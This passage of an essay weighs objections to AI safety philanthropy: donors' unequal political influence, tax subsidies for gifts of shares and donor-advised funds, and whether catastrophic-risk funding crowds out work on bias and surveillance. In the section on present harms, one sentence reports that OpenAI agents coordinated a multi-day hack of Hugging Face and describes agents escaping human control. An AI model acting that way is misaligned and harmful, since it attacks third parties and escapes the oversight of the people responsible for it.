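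Lechterman also feared that effective altruists would handle politics badly because they would look for measurable wins. Singer, the philosopher who inspired much of the movement, had praised an Oxfam campaign in Ghana for an estimated one-year return of 580%. Lechterman pointed out that the government could reverse the policy in its next budget. He preferred the approach that the political scientist Steven Teles has described among American conservative donors, who spent years building organisations without demanding quick results. Coefficient Giving's investment in training and research groups looks more like that approach. Lechterman's complaint about measurement therefore largely doesn't apply to it, but his complaint about unequal influence applies more strongly, because such patient donors can gain a great deal of political power.

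That influence may be hard to see when it comes through experts. A legislator might consult five specialists on a bill without knowing that one funder had paid for the work of all five. Even if all of them were sincere and the funder had never told them what to say, the funder would have helped determine which views had specialists to defend them, while citizens who disagreed might not be able to pay for even one specialist.

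The specialists also depend on grantmakers. A researcher whose salary comes from a renewable grant has reason to be careful about criticising the grantmaker. Lechterman notes that republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit think competition among private benefactors can reduce domination, whereas followers of Kant think only legal guarantees will free people from subjection to the will of private parties. By Pettit's standard, AI safety researchers should become freer as the OpenAI Foundation and Longview expand and Coefficient Giving's share falls. The Kantian standard would require something like public funding that researchers had a secure legal claim to.

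Lechterman suggests ways to soften the dilemma but finds none completely satisfying. Donors can run temporary demonstrations and hand them over to public authorities, help the people affected to speak for themselves, or limit their advocacy to resisting other powerful interests. His later book apparently goes further. In *Response to Theodore M. Lechterman's Review of Private Virtues, Public Vices*, Saunders-Hastings says he would leave essential public goods, and decisions about them, to public institutions. Protection from a catastrophe that could kill everyone seems as essential as any public good. On that view, private funders could at most fill the gap until governments were ready to take over.

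### Whether all spending is power

Some defenders of philanthropy reject the argument for all causes, not just AI or schools. In *Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cullen O'Keefe points out that all spending is an exercise of power, because it directs money to one end instead of another. Nobody thinks the public should have to approve his spending $10 on a book instead of giving it to GiveWell. He argues that scrutinising gifts more closely than selfish spending would discourage generosity.

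Alexander had made a related complaint in Slate Star Codex's *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (2019). He had heard people criticise Mark Zuckerberg for years for donating $100 million to schools in Newark, but had never heard of Zuckerberg's $59 million mansion at Lake Tahoe. He reasoned that if billionaires face more hostility for giving money away than for buying houses, they will buy more houses.

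A commenter on O'Keefe's post replied that selfish spending may waste money but doesn't take over the role of government, whereas a donor who designs private schools to replace public ones does. O'Keefe answered that he sees no real moral difference between acting and failing to act, so a rich person who withholds a gift affects others just as much as one who makes it. Withholding a gift may affect people's welfare as much as making it, but it has less effect on their control over public decisions, since Newark's officials still decide what happens in the city's schools when Zuckerberg buys a mansion instead.

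The commenter's reply means that the objection can't be aimed at philanthropy alone. A billionaire who buys a newspaper to change an election also uses private wealth for public influence, even if the paper makes a profit. O'Keefe also argued that the public has already approved large gifts, because elected legislatures chose to permit and subsidise them. But voters can approve of charitable giving in general without approving every public decision that a donor influences.

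### Whether the sums are too small to matter

Alexander's best-known reply is that billionaires' philanthropy is too small for people worried about threats to democracy to focus on. In Slate Star Codex he put it at about $10 billion a year, against a federal budget of $4 trillion, 400 times as much. California's high-speed rail project was $40 billion over budget. The ratio is about the same in more recent figures. *Are Billionaire Philanthropists Effective in Their Altruism?* compares a federal budget of almost $7 trillion in 2024 with $16 billion from the top 50 donors.

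The critics care about control over particular public decisions, so they think it is a mistake to compare a gift with the whole federal budget. A state that already spends billions on schools may still change its plans to win a much smaller grant if that is the only new money on offer. Alexander's own evidence supports the critics. He estimated that the federal government spent about $369 million a year primarily on climate change, and noted that the Hewlett Foundation had pledged $600 million to the cause in 2017. He was comparing a whole pledge with one year's spending, and had little confidence in the federal figure. But if he was even roughly right, a donor with far less money than the government can outspend it on a specific problem. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Rockefeller Foundation spent more on war relief during the First World War than any other single body,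 including the federal government.

AI safety is another such case. Coefficient Giving's money is a tiny fraction of what is spent in American public life, but it gives the organisation a large share of control over the whole field.

Alexander also denied that the government represents people well enough to deserve the deference critics show it. When he wrote, Congress had an approval rating of 19% and Gates had a rating of 76%. He argued that having many independent donors protects society from a single government's mistakes. For example, after President George W. Bush restricted federal money for stem cell research in 2001, the billionaire Eli Broad gave $25 million to the field. Reich himself told the Asterisk audience that he knows the flaws of real democracies and wants to fix them.

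Popularity doesn't make donors accountable, however. Voters can remove an unpopular member of Congress, but they couldn't remove Gates from his foundation if he became unpopular. The argument from many independent donors is better, and it gives the public a reason to want rich people to fund things that politicians neglect. But it requires many donors, and AI safety has depended mostly on one rather than the "hundreds of different actors" that Slate Star Codex imagines pursuing their own projects.

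### Whether effective altruism neglects politics

In *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, the philosopher Christopher Freiman (2025) defends effective altruists against the charge that they ignore political causes. He imagines hundreds of children drowning in a lake while a town builds a fence around it. A volunteer can save several children as a lifeguard or join the builders, who will succeed or fail whether or not she helps. Freiman argues that she should save the children, even though the missing fence is the root cause of the drownings. Likewise, he argues, most people do more good by giving to an effective charity than by contributing to political reform when their contribution changes nothing. If political work would do the most good, effective altruism already recommends it.

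This is a good answer to critics who think everyone should attack root causes. It applies much less to a funder that can commit $1 billion in a year, because that funder could pay for most of the fence. Freiman's reasoning would then imply that the funder should enter politics whenever that did the most good, and Lechterman's worry about the unequal influence of wealth would fully apply. Freiman doesn't try to answer that worry. He limits his case to the duty to help others and leaves open whether people have other moral reasons that affect how they should take part in politics.

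## The argument that tax breaks make donors answerable to the public

The United States government collects less tax from people who give, and other taxpayers have to make up the difference or accept less public spending. Large gifts are therefore only partly a free use of donors' own money, though donors often describe them that way. Reich (2012), in *Philanthropy and Real Utopia*, argued that people should be free to give away what they own, but that a state that rewards them for it has to justify the reward to everyone else. Other citizens lose some public spending, and they also lose control, since they cannot vote out a foundation's trustees. Through the tax break, atheists help pay for churches and Catholics help pay for Planned Parenthood. If taxpayers bear part of the cost of each deductible gift, donors owe them some account of how they use the money.

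The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026) puts charitable tax subsidies at $78 billion for fiscal year 2026, not counting the estate tax or charities' untaxed investment income. It also cites an estimate that the top 1% of taxpayers will get 63.5% of the benefit from the charitable deduction in 2026.

### The price of a $100 gift

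Suppose a donor in the top tax bracket owns $100 of shares that cost almost nothing, as a founder's shares usually do. If the donor sells them, they owe $23.80 in federal capital gains tax, at 23.8%, and keep $76.20. If the donor gives them to a public charity instead, nobody pays that tax, and the donor can also deduct the full $100 from other income. The top rate of income tax is 37%, but since 2026 a deduction in that bracket saves only 35 cents on the dollar, so the donor's income tax falls by $35. The gift therefore costs the donor $41.20, which is the $76.20 they would have kept minus the $35 saved. The charity receives $100, and the treasury loses the other $58.80.

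| Gift of $100 | Income tax saved | Capital gains tax avoided | Donor's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, top-bracket donor who itemises | $35 | $23.80 | $41.20 |
| Cash, same donor | $35 | none | $65 |
| Shares, donor who does not itemise, 23.8% gains rate | none | $23.80 | $76.20 |
| Shares, donor who does not itemise, 15% gains rate | none | $15 | $85 |

Donors who itemise list their deductible expenses one by one. Everyone else takes a standard deduction, a fixed sum that doesn't depend on what they gave. Kraschel and York (2025) estimate in *Changes to Charitable Giving Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* that nearly 86% of taxpayers will take the standard deduction in 2026. Giving the same $100 of shares therefore costs most people about twice as much as it costs someone in the top bracket.

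Federal tax rates alone give a top-bracket donor a subsidy of about $1.40 for each dollar of the donor's own, though state income taxes can raise that. Berger told the Asterisk audience that the subsidy could approach two dollars. Berger also said that people who don't itemise get nothing, but they avoid capital gains tax on shares they give, and from 2026 they can deduct up to $1,000 of gifts, or $2,000 for a married couple. The deduction covers only cash, according to Haynes Boone's *One Big Beautiful Bill Revamps Charitable Giving Tax Rules*, so it doesn't help with the gift of shares in the table. PCA Foundation's *The Impact of the “One Big Beautiful Bill” on Charitable Giving* adds that it doesn't cover gifts to donor-advised funds either.

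### What Congress changed in 2025

Congress created the new deduction in its July 2025 tax law, which also reduced the benefit for rich donors. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (2026) explains that taxpayers in the top bracket must reduce their itemised deductions by two thirty-sevenths before applying the 37% rate. Each dollar of their original deductions therefore saves them 35 cents in tax, the same as in the 35% bracket. Before the change, the top-bracket donor of shares would have saved $37 in income tax and paid $39.20 for the gift, so the new limit moved $2 of the cost from the public to the donor.

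Donors who itemise also lose the deduction on the first part of their giving, up to 0.5% of their income. Someone with an income of $200,000 who gives $10,000 can now deduct $9,000. Kraschel and York report that this floor will raise about $63 billion through 2034, while the deduction for people who don't itemise will cost about $74 billion.

Large foundations pay a 1.39% tax on their investment income. The House of Representatives voted to raise the rate to 10% for foundations with more than $5 billion in assets, with lower rates for smaller ones, but the Congressional Research Service reports that the final law left the increase out.

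### Why a billionaire may save less

The worked example assumes that the donor has enough taxable income to use the whole deduction. Many billionaires don't, because their wealth is in unsold shares, and US law doesn't tax a gain until the owner sells. The law also limits what donors of appreciated shares can deduct each year to 30% of their income for gifts to public charities, including donor-advised funds, and 20% for gifts to most private foundations. They can carry any excess forward for five years.

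A donor with an income of $50 million a year gives a foundation $1 billion of listed shares that cost the donor nothing. The donor can deduct $10 million a year for six years, or $60 million in total. At 35%, the deductions save $21 million in tax, about 2% of the gift. Giving through a donor-advised fund instead would raise the saving to about 3%.

The public's full share of the cost depends on what the donor would otherwise have done with the stock. If the donor would have sold it, the gift also avoids $238 million in capital gains tax, and the public bears about 26% of the cost. If the donor would have kept it for life, the gift avoids no capital gains tax, because nobody pays that tax on gains that built up before the owner's death. The gift may still avoid estate tax, which takes 40% of whatever a person leaves to heirs above $15 million. If the donor would have left the stock to children,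 the public's share rises to about 41%, assuming the estate would have paid the tax in full. If the donor would have left it to charity, the gift avoids no estate tax, because bequests to charity are also deductible, and the public's share is only the original 2%.

Shares in private companies complicate the argument further, because the deduction depends on who receives them. A donor who gives them to a public charity or donor-advised fund can deduct their full market value, but a gift to most private foundations is deductible only up to what the donor paid for the shares, which for a founder may be close to nothing. Listed shares qualify for the full deduction either way.

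### How the tax break varies between vehicles

AI safety donors use several vehicles, and the taxpayer's claim on them differs a great deal from one to the next.

| Vehicle | Deduction for a gift of shares | Tax on investment income | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | up to 20% of income | 1.39% | major donors and grants |
| Donor-advised fund | up to 30% of income | none | the sponsor's totals, but not each account |
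| LLC | none until it gives to a charity | usually the owner's own tax | almost nothing |
| 501(c)(4) | none | usually none | a return without donors' names |

Good Ventures is a private foundation, so Moskovitz and Tuna could deduct their gifts to it, up to yearly limits. Its investments then grow almost untaxed. At a 10% annual return, a dollar grows to about $2.59 in ten years untaxed, but to $1.84 if the owner pays 37% tax on each year's return. The advantage is smaller for donors who would otherwise have kept their shares, because they would have owed no tax on the gains until they sold. Outsiders can see the foundation's tax returns but not the couple's, so they can't work out how much the couple have saved. If their taxable income has been small compared with their gifts, they may have been able to deduct only a small part of what they gave.

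A donor who spends through an LLC gets no tax break for paying a consultant or investing in a company. If the LLC gives to a charity, the owner can normally claim the same deduction as for a direct gift.

Gifts to a 501(c)(4) such as the Coefficient Giving Action Fund are not deductible, which removes the $35 in the worked example, but they can still cost the public money. A donor who gives shares to such a group instead of selling them generally owes no capital gains tax on them, so the $100 gift would cost $76.20 to someone who would otherwise have sold. The group is also exempt from most income tax. The Supreme Court, in a 1983 decision that Reich quotes, called both exemptions and deductions "a form of subsidy that is administered through the tax system".

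The largest subsidies per dollar may go to Anthropic's employees. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company reached a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it listed in November, and that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. An employee who then sells $10 million of shares that cost almost nothing will have about $10 million of taxable income that year, enough to deduct $3 million of shares given to a donor-advised fund. If the donated shares have risen greatly in value since the employee got them, the public's part would be close to the full 59%.

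Anthropic's co-founders are in nearly the opposite position. Pollard reports that their pledge to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion at the listing price, although Canelakes (2026) stresses in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that they can withdraw it. If a founder with little other income gives 80 of every 100 shares to public charities and sells the other 20, the 30% ceiling limits the deduction to the value of six shares. The income tax saved is then less than 3% of the gift.

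Canelakes also reports that Anthropic matches employees' gifts at up to three to one. At that rate, a top-bracket employee who gives $100 of shares at a personal cost of $41.20 directs $400 to charity. Shareholders bear most of the cost of the match. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company recorded a non-cash expense for its charitable commitments in figures it gave prospective investors. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. A company can deduct only the part of its gifts that falls between 1% and 10% of its taxable income, so one with little profit would save little tax by giving.

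### Gifts without a subsidy

If donors were answerable to the public only because of the tax break, a lobbying campaign funded with taxed income would need less justification than a tax-deductible gift of mosquito nets. That is an odd result, because gifts to 501(c)(4) groups, which can lobby without limit and without publicly naming their donors, may give donors the most influence over public decisions.

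The political-equality objection still applies to them, because it doesn't depend on tax breaks. Reich's two arguments support different demands. The power a gift confers is a reason to examine it, whether or not it was subsidized. The subsidy is a reason for taxpayers to know what they helped buy and whether it was worth the cost. Someone who rejects the first argument, perhaps because they think all spending is a form of power, can still accept the second.

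US law partly ties tax breaks to disclosure. Donors to foundations get a deduction, and the foundations must disclose their donors and grants. Putting money into an LLC brings no deduction by itself, and LLCs disclose very little. Donor-advised funds are an exception, because their donors get a more generous deduction than foundation donors do, yet the public learns less about where the money goes.

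### The dispute over donor-advised funds

Reich called donor-advised funds "a scandal" at the debate because of the delays they allow. Berger answered that they were not among the two or three worst problems in the tax treatment of charity. He thought the exemption for appreciated shares and the larger deductions for people in higher brackets did more to favour the rich. Reich agreed that the funds did not belong at the very top of the list.

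The worked example supports Berger on the size of the subsidy. If Congress abolished donor-advised funds, the top-bracket donor could still give the same shares to an operating charity at the same cost of $41.20. If Congress instead taxed the gain on donated shares, the cost would rise to $65. The overall figures on delay are also less alarming than Reich's description suggests. In 2023, donors put $59.4 billion into these accounts and the accounts granted $54.8 billion to charities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many accounts could still be dormant despite these totals.

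For AI safety, the lack of disclosure may be a more serious problem than slow spending, because donors who expect powerful AI within a few years have their own reasons to spend quickly. If hundreds of Anthropic employees give through these accounts, the public won't be able to tell from tax returns which of them funded which AI policy groups, or how much of the field depends on one company's staff.

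### Whether voters have already approved the subsidy

In *Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy*, O'Keefe argues that the public has already approved large gifts, mainly because elected legislatures chose to subsidize them through the tax code. Critics who think the subsidy was a bad decision are objecting to the policy rather than to how it was made. If they say the legislative process was flawed, O'Keefe asks why they would trust the same process to spend the money better.

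The deduction's legislative history is a strong answer to anyone who calls the deduction itself illegitimate. Congress created it in 1917, when its sponsor feared that high wartime taxes would absorb money the rich had been giving to charity. Congress has revised it many times since, and the 2025 law shows that legislators still argue over its terms.

But donors are still answerable to the public under O'Keefe's argument. The legislatures that granted the tax break also attached conditions to it, including requirements that foundations pay out a minimum amount and make their tax returns public. If the legislatures' approval makes the tax break legitimate, it makes the conditions legitimate too. Voters can ask for stricter conditions without claiming that the present system is undemocratic. A commenter on O'Keefe's post similarly argued that people can support democracy without thinking every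 arrangement a democracy has made is ideal.

### Whether a deduction is a subsidy

The argument starts from the claim that the deduction subsidises wealthy givers. *Plutocrats or Pluralists?*, a review of Reich's *Just Giving* from the donor association Philanthropy Roundtable, calls that claim "highly debatable" and says that Reich dismisses the arguments against it too lightly.

Reich's 2012 essay sets out the best known of those arguments, from the legal scholar William Andrews. Andrews held that an income tax should fall on what people consume or save, and that money given away is neither, so it was never properly part of the donor's taxable income. Reich replies that many donors do get something for themselves, such as status, pleasure or good seats at the opera. He adds that on Andrews's reasoning a billionaire who gave Walmart $1 million to fight unions should get a deduction as well.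 He also borrows an argument from the philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel, who hold that property rights depend on law, including tax law, so no one has a natural claim to pre-tax income. That last argument helps Reich less than it seems to, because without a natural starting point for tax, calling the deduction a subsidy depends on a view about what a fair tax system would collect.

The dispute matters less for AI fortunes than for ordinary salaries. Someone who earns $100 and gives it away pays no tax on money she never consumed, as Andrews would want. But a founder who gives away $100 of shares has never paid tax on the gain, and the deduction also shelters $100 of other income, which the founder can spend on a house. Even if Andrews was right about gifts of cash, his argument doesn't justify this second benefit.

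### What donors would owe

If the public pays part of the cost of a donation, the least it can ask for is disclosure. Sponsors of donor-advised funds could report contributions and grants for each account, which would bring their reporting closer to that of foundations. The Congressional Research Service also lists proposals to set a minimum payout for these accounts or to make donors distribute the money within five to seven years. Such rules would hardly affect a funder that is already spending as fast as it can, but they would stop new donors from taking a tax break in 2027 and putting off the grants indefinitely.

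Reich would go further and replace the deduction with a flat tax credit, for example 25% of each gift, capped at $1,000 a year. Everyone who owed enough tax would save $25 on a $100 gift, whatever their bracket, and giving beyond $4,000 a year would earn no further credit. He also mentions a Hungarian law that lets citizens direct 1% of their income tax to an organisation they choose. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, a reply to Reich, proposes taxing philanthropists more and awarding the proceeds by jury or lottery to projects that anyone could propose.

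Philanthropy Roundtable predicts that Reich's credit would dramatically reduce giving and invite politicians to meddle. The first prediction is plausible for some donors. The top-bracket donor in the example would save almost no income tax, so the cost of the $100 gift of shares would rise from $41.20 to about $76. The Congressional Research Service's review of the evidence suggests that a 10% increase in the cost of giving reduces gifts by about 5%, although one study found an effect more than three times as strong among people with incomes over $1 million. If those estimates hold for so large an increase, gifts would fall by between a quarter and two-thirds. But billionaires who already reach the yearly ceilings would lose much less than the donor in the example, so they would have less reason to cut back.

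None of this would give taxpayers a right to choose which causes donors support. If everyone could veto the gifts they helped pay for, atheists could block donations to churches and Catholics could block donations to Planned Parenthood. Reich thinks the best reason for a subsidy is that it helps people pursue aims that most voters don't share. He quotes Justice Lewis Powell's view that tax exemptions encourage "diverse, indeed often sharply conflicting, activities and viewpoints". Research on catastrophic AI risk fits that purpose well because few Americans rank it first.

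The public can still set general conditions on tax breaks. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the government's decision to withdraw tax exemption from Bob Jones University, which refused to admit people in interracial marriages. Congress could likewise require every donor who gets a tax break to disclose more or spend sooner, but that would not entitle a majority to redirect Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget to lowering the cost of living.

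## The objection that funding for catastrophic risk crowds out present harms

Researchers who study bias, fraud and surveillance argue that spending on catastrophic risk takes resources from people whom AI systems already harm. This objection would stand even if AI safety donors received no tax break. It combines the claims that safety donors draw away money, researchers, public attention and legislators' time. Each claim needs different evidence. For example, donors could leave the budgets of civil rights groups untouched and still take up most of the time Congress spends on AI.

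### The critics' case

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks and the congressional fellowships it helped pay for. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the network's focus on speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared that lawmakers would neglect AI systems that were already introducing bias, spreading misinformation and weakening privacy.

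Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, explained why lawmakers might not address both catastrophic risks and present harms. Congress has so little time for technology, he said, that reformers may get only "one shot" before it stops paying attention. If he is right, experts on extinction could crowd out concerns about bias just by reaching legislators first, without persuading anyone that bias is unimportant. Groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League had held their own Capitol Hill briefing that September, but Raji thought the safety funders' network was much better coordinated.

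The harms these critics have in mind are well documented. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care and language models with a hidden bias against speakers of a dialect.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres focus on ideology. In a 2024 paper, they group effective altruism, longtermism, transhumanism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL and trace them to the first wave of eugenics. As Silva summarises the paper, these movements promise a utopia built with superintelligent machines and warn of an apocalypse if the machines go wrong, and the warning spurs their members to build the machines first. On this account, donors neglect present harms because of their beliefs, so a larger budget wouldn't change their priorities.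 In 2023, when an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, all other issues "cease to even matter".

Where an idea came from doesn't determine whether a risk is real, and a donor can fear an AI catastrophe without being a longtermist, since it would kill people who are alive today. But Tegmark's answer supports part of the argument, because someone who reasons that way will rank surveillance below extinction no matter how much evidence of surveillance accumulates.

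Other critics focus on the evidence rather than the ideology. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that sixty years of AI research had produced no system that repeatedly improves itself or strategically works against its makers, while job losses and concentrated power were already visible. That contrast weakened in 2026, when OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. AI agents that escape human control are now a present harm too, although not yet a catastrophic one. According to Coefficient Giving, the chief scientist of its grantee Redwood Research helped to investigate the hack independently.

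### Whether the money would have gone to present harms

AI safety receives far more philanthropic money than work on present harms does. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, launched the Humanity AI coalition. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five priorities: democracy, education, culture, work and security. The commitment averages $100 million a year over five years. The funders in Manifund's tally gave about $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give roughly $1.8 billion in 2026, which is eighteen times Humanity AI's yearly average.

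The gap is more striking for individual organisations. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the coalition's first joint grants, from May 2026. DAIR and the AI Now Institute, two of the best-known critics of the AI industry, received $500,000 each. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, the new alignment organisation, was 320 times as large. Humanity AI set aside another $10 million for an open call, launched in September, for projects led by the communities that AI affects (Humanity AI, 2026).

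The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Manifund counts some grants twice, and its total includes the OpenAI Foundation, which also plans to fund work on how AI affects young people. Humanity AI is also only one source of funding for work on present harms. European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* announces a smaller pool for similar work. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* reports that donors had already committed hundreds of millions of dollars to ethical AI, including $30 million from the Knight Foundation for an institute at Georgetown University. But some of Humanity AI's budget will go to the arts and helping schools use AI well rather than to preventing harm. These corrections are unlikely to close a gap of several hundred million dollars a year.

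But a large funding gap isn't evidence of crowding out unless the safety donors would otherwise have paid for work on present harms. Judging by the other causes they support, Moskovitz and Tuna probably wouldn't have. If Coefficient Giving closed its AI programme tomorrow, malaria charities would have a better chance of getting the money than researchers who audit hiring software.

There is also little sign that donors have switched from one agenda to the other. In July 2026, Manifund observed that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much safety money from new donors, so most of it still came from people who had worried about catastrophe for years. Foundations concerned with present harms have meanwhile increased their commitments, and at least one, Humanity AI founding member Packard, funds both kinds of work. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*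 records $450,000 in grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring scientists together to discuss reducing risks from AI.

The critics have a better case about donors who haven't chosen a cause. Anthropic's employees may soon have tens of billions of dollars to give away, and many of them will want advice. Coefficient Giving is expanding its advisory service for major philanthropists, according to Manifund, and Longview already offers one. An engineer with no fixed views about causes, who might otherwise have funded a privacy group, could fund alignment research because an adviser recommended it. Nobody can yet measure how often that will happen, because much of this wealth is still in shares that employees can't sell or give away.

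### Researchers

Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by subject. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Direct harms to society came up in 11% of safety papers and 78% of ethics papers. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none made it their main subject.

Part of that contrast comes from the definitions. Silva's method puts each paper in exactly one category and defines ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, so a paper on how a safety filter treats Black users might count as ethics. The method also uses only titles and abstracts, so it misses anything that appears only in the body of a paper. The growth of safety research is less likely to be a product of the method, because *Brainrot* (2026), which searches for keywords and uses a wider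 definition of safety, also shows a rise, from about 600 papers in 2022 to over 2,000 in 2025.

But research on present harms also grew over the same period. By Silva's count, the two largest conferences on AI ethics accepted 138 papers in 2020 and 444 in 2025, about 3.2 times as many. The whole set of conferences grew about 2.9 times, so ethics research at those two venues kept its share of a fast-growing field. The evidence in *Whose fairness?* (2026) is less reassuring. In its collection of 692 papers on bias and fairness, yearly output roughly tripled between 2021 and 2025, but nearly all of the increase came before 2024. The counts for the last three full years were 145, 154 and 156, so growth had nearly stopped just as safety research was taking off.

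That levelling off fits the critics' claim, but it would also fit a field that had finished an early burst of growth. Telling the two apart would require knowing what safety researchers would have worked on otherwise. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) provides indirect evidence. It examined co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers and found that 83% of collaborations linked authors from the same field. The links between the fields depended heavily on a few people, with the best-connected 1% of authors lying on 58% of the shortest paths from one field to the other.

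If the fields are so separate, safety funders probably recruit mostly from general machine learning rather than from ethics. But the 83% figure may overstate the separation. About half of authors with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both fields, so many researchers could plausibly move in either direction.

Money matters to those researchers and to students who haven't specialised. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to raise salaries to compete for talent. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation it funds, offers up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's programme for founders of new organisations, automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic AI risk, according to Manifund. Someone who wants to audit welfare algorithms can't get a grant from the programme for that idea,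 but might get one for a different idea. These incentives probably draw some talent away from work on present harms, though nobody has measured this.

### Public attention

Political scientists have tested the claim about public attention directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each participant in the main treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI threatening humanity, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic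 but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years, and how great the impact would be. The table gives the average change among people who had read about existential risk.

| Rating | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not comparable | +0.25 |
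| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not comparable | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |

The significance labels are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, because some results will look significant by chance. The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, but the other three rows don't show the consistent falls that would be expected if the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms. Only one figure is negative. It narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, with an adjusted *P* value of 0.051, and did not reappear in the larger third study, where people in every group also rated immediate harms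 as more likely than existential ones.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post defending concern about existential risk, concludes from this experiment that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

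The experiment has little bearing on Venkatasubramanian's argument, because participants could give every harm a high rating, whereas a Senate committee that spends a day on biological weapons can't spend the same day on facial recognition. Participants read five headlines once, while congressional staff may hear from the same funded experts for years. The experiment also didn't test what happens when an editor replaces a story about bias with one about extinction, because the control group read no headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the results count against distraction in individuals but leave open how institutions set agendas, fund work and direct regulators' attention.

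Safety campaigners also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group. A funder that wants popular support for regulation would therefore do better to join the campaigns on chatbots and unemployment than to crowd them out.

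### Which laws passed

Most of the prominent laws passed in the following years did not deal mainly with catastrophic risk. This is evidence against the claim that catastrophic risk took up legislators' only chance to legislate.

| Law | Enacted | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024 | both present harms and risks from the most capable models |
| Colorado AI Act | 2024 | discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending |
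| Take It Down Act, United States | 2025 | sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | catastrophic risk |
| California SB 243 | 2025 | companion chatbots, including protections for children |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | catastrophic risk |

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on catastrophic risk, and signed more than a dozen other AI bills, several of them on deepfakes. A year later he signed SB 53 and SB 243 about two weeks apart. Congress passed the Take It Down Act but not the licensing plan for advanced AI that had worried Raji in 2023. It had also been failing to pass a general privacy law for years before AI safety funders had much presence in Washington.

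Governments moved to delay some rules on present harms. Colorado's legislators postponed their discrimination law from February to June 2026 after businesses objected. In Europe, the duties for developers of the most capable models began to apply in August 2025. Three months later, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit. Critics would have predicted this order, but the Commission said that technical standards weren't ready and that companies needed lighter burdens. The AI Act's bans on practices such as social scoring had already taken effect in February 2025. The European AI & Society Fund credits its own grantees with helping to win protections against social scoring, discrimination and biometric surveillance, so groups with modest budgets could still influence the law.

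Legislators can also consider existential risk and put other problems first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a British House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The committee still wanted governments to take catastrophic risks seriously, because it could not rule them out.

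None of this shows what legislators would have done without AI safety funding. Congress might have passed a stronger discrimination law in 2024 if its staff had spent 2023 on nothing else. But the record is evidence against the idea that legislatures act on AI once and then stop. State legislatures in particular have returned to the subject every year, and laws on catastrophic risk have passed alongside laws on present harms.

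### Whether the two agendas need the same rules

Defenders of AI safety funding reply that regulators need many of the same tools for present and catastrophic harms. Testing a model before release can reveal bias as well as an ability to help build weapons. Incident reports can cover both, and a developer who is liable for damage has a reason to prevent either. According to Manifund, Jaan Tallinn's funding priorities include liability laws and labelling requirements, which could help someone deceived by a deepfake. Roytburg and Miller suggest that auditors looking for bias could use the interpretability methods that safety researchers have developed to study what happens inside AI models. They would also like safety researchers to borrow methods from ethics for letting the public help decide which human values a system should follow.

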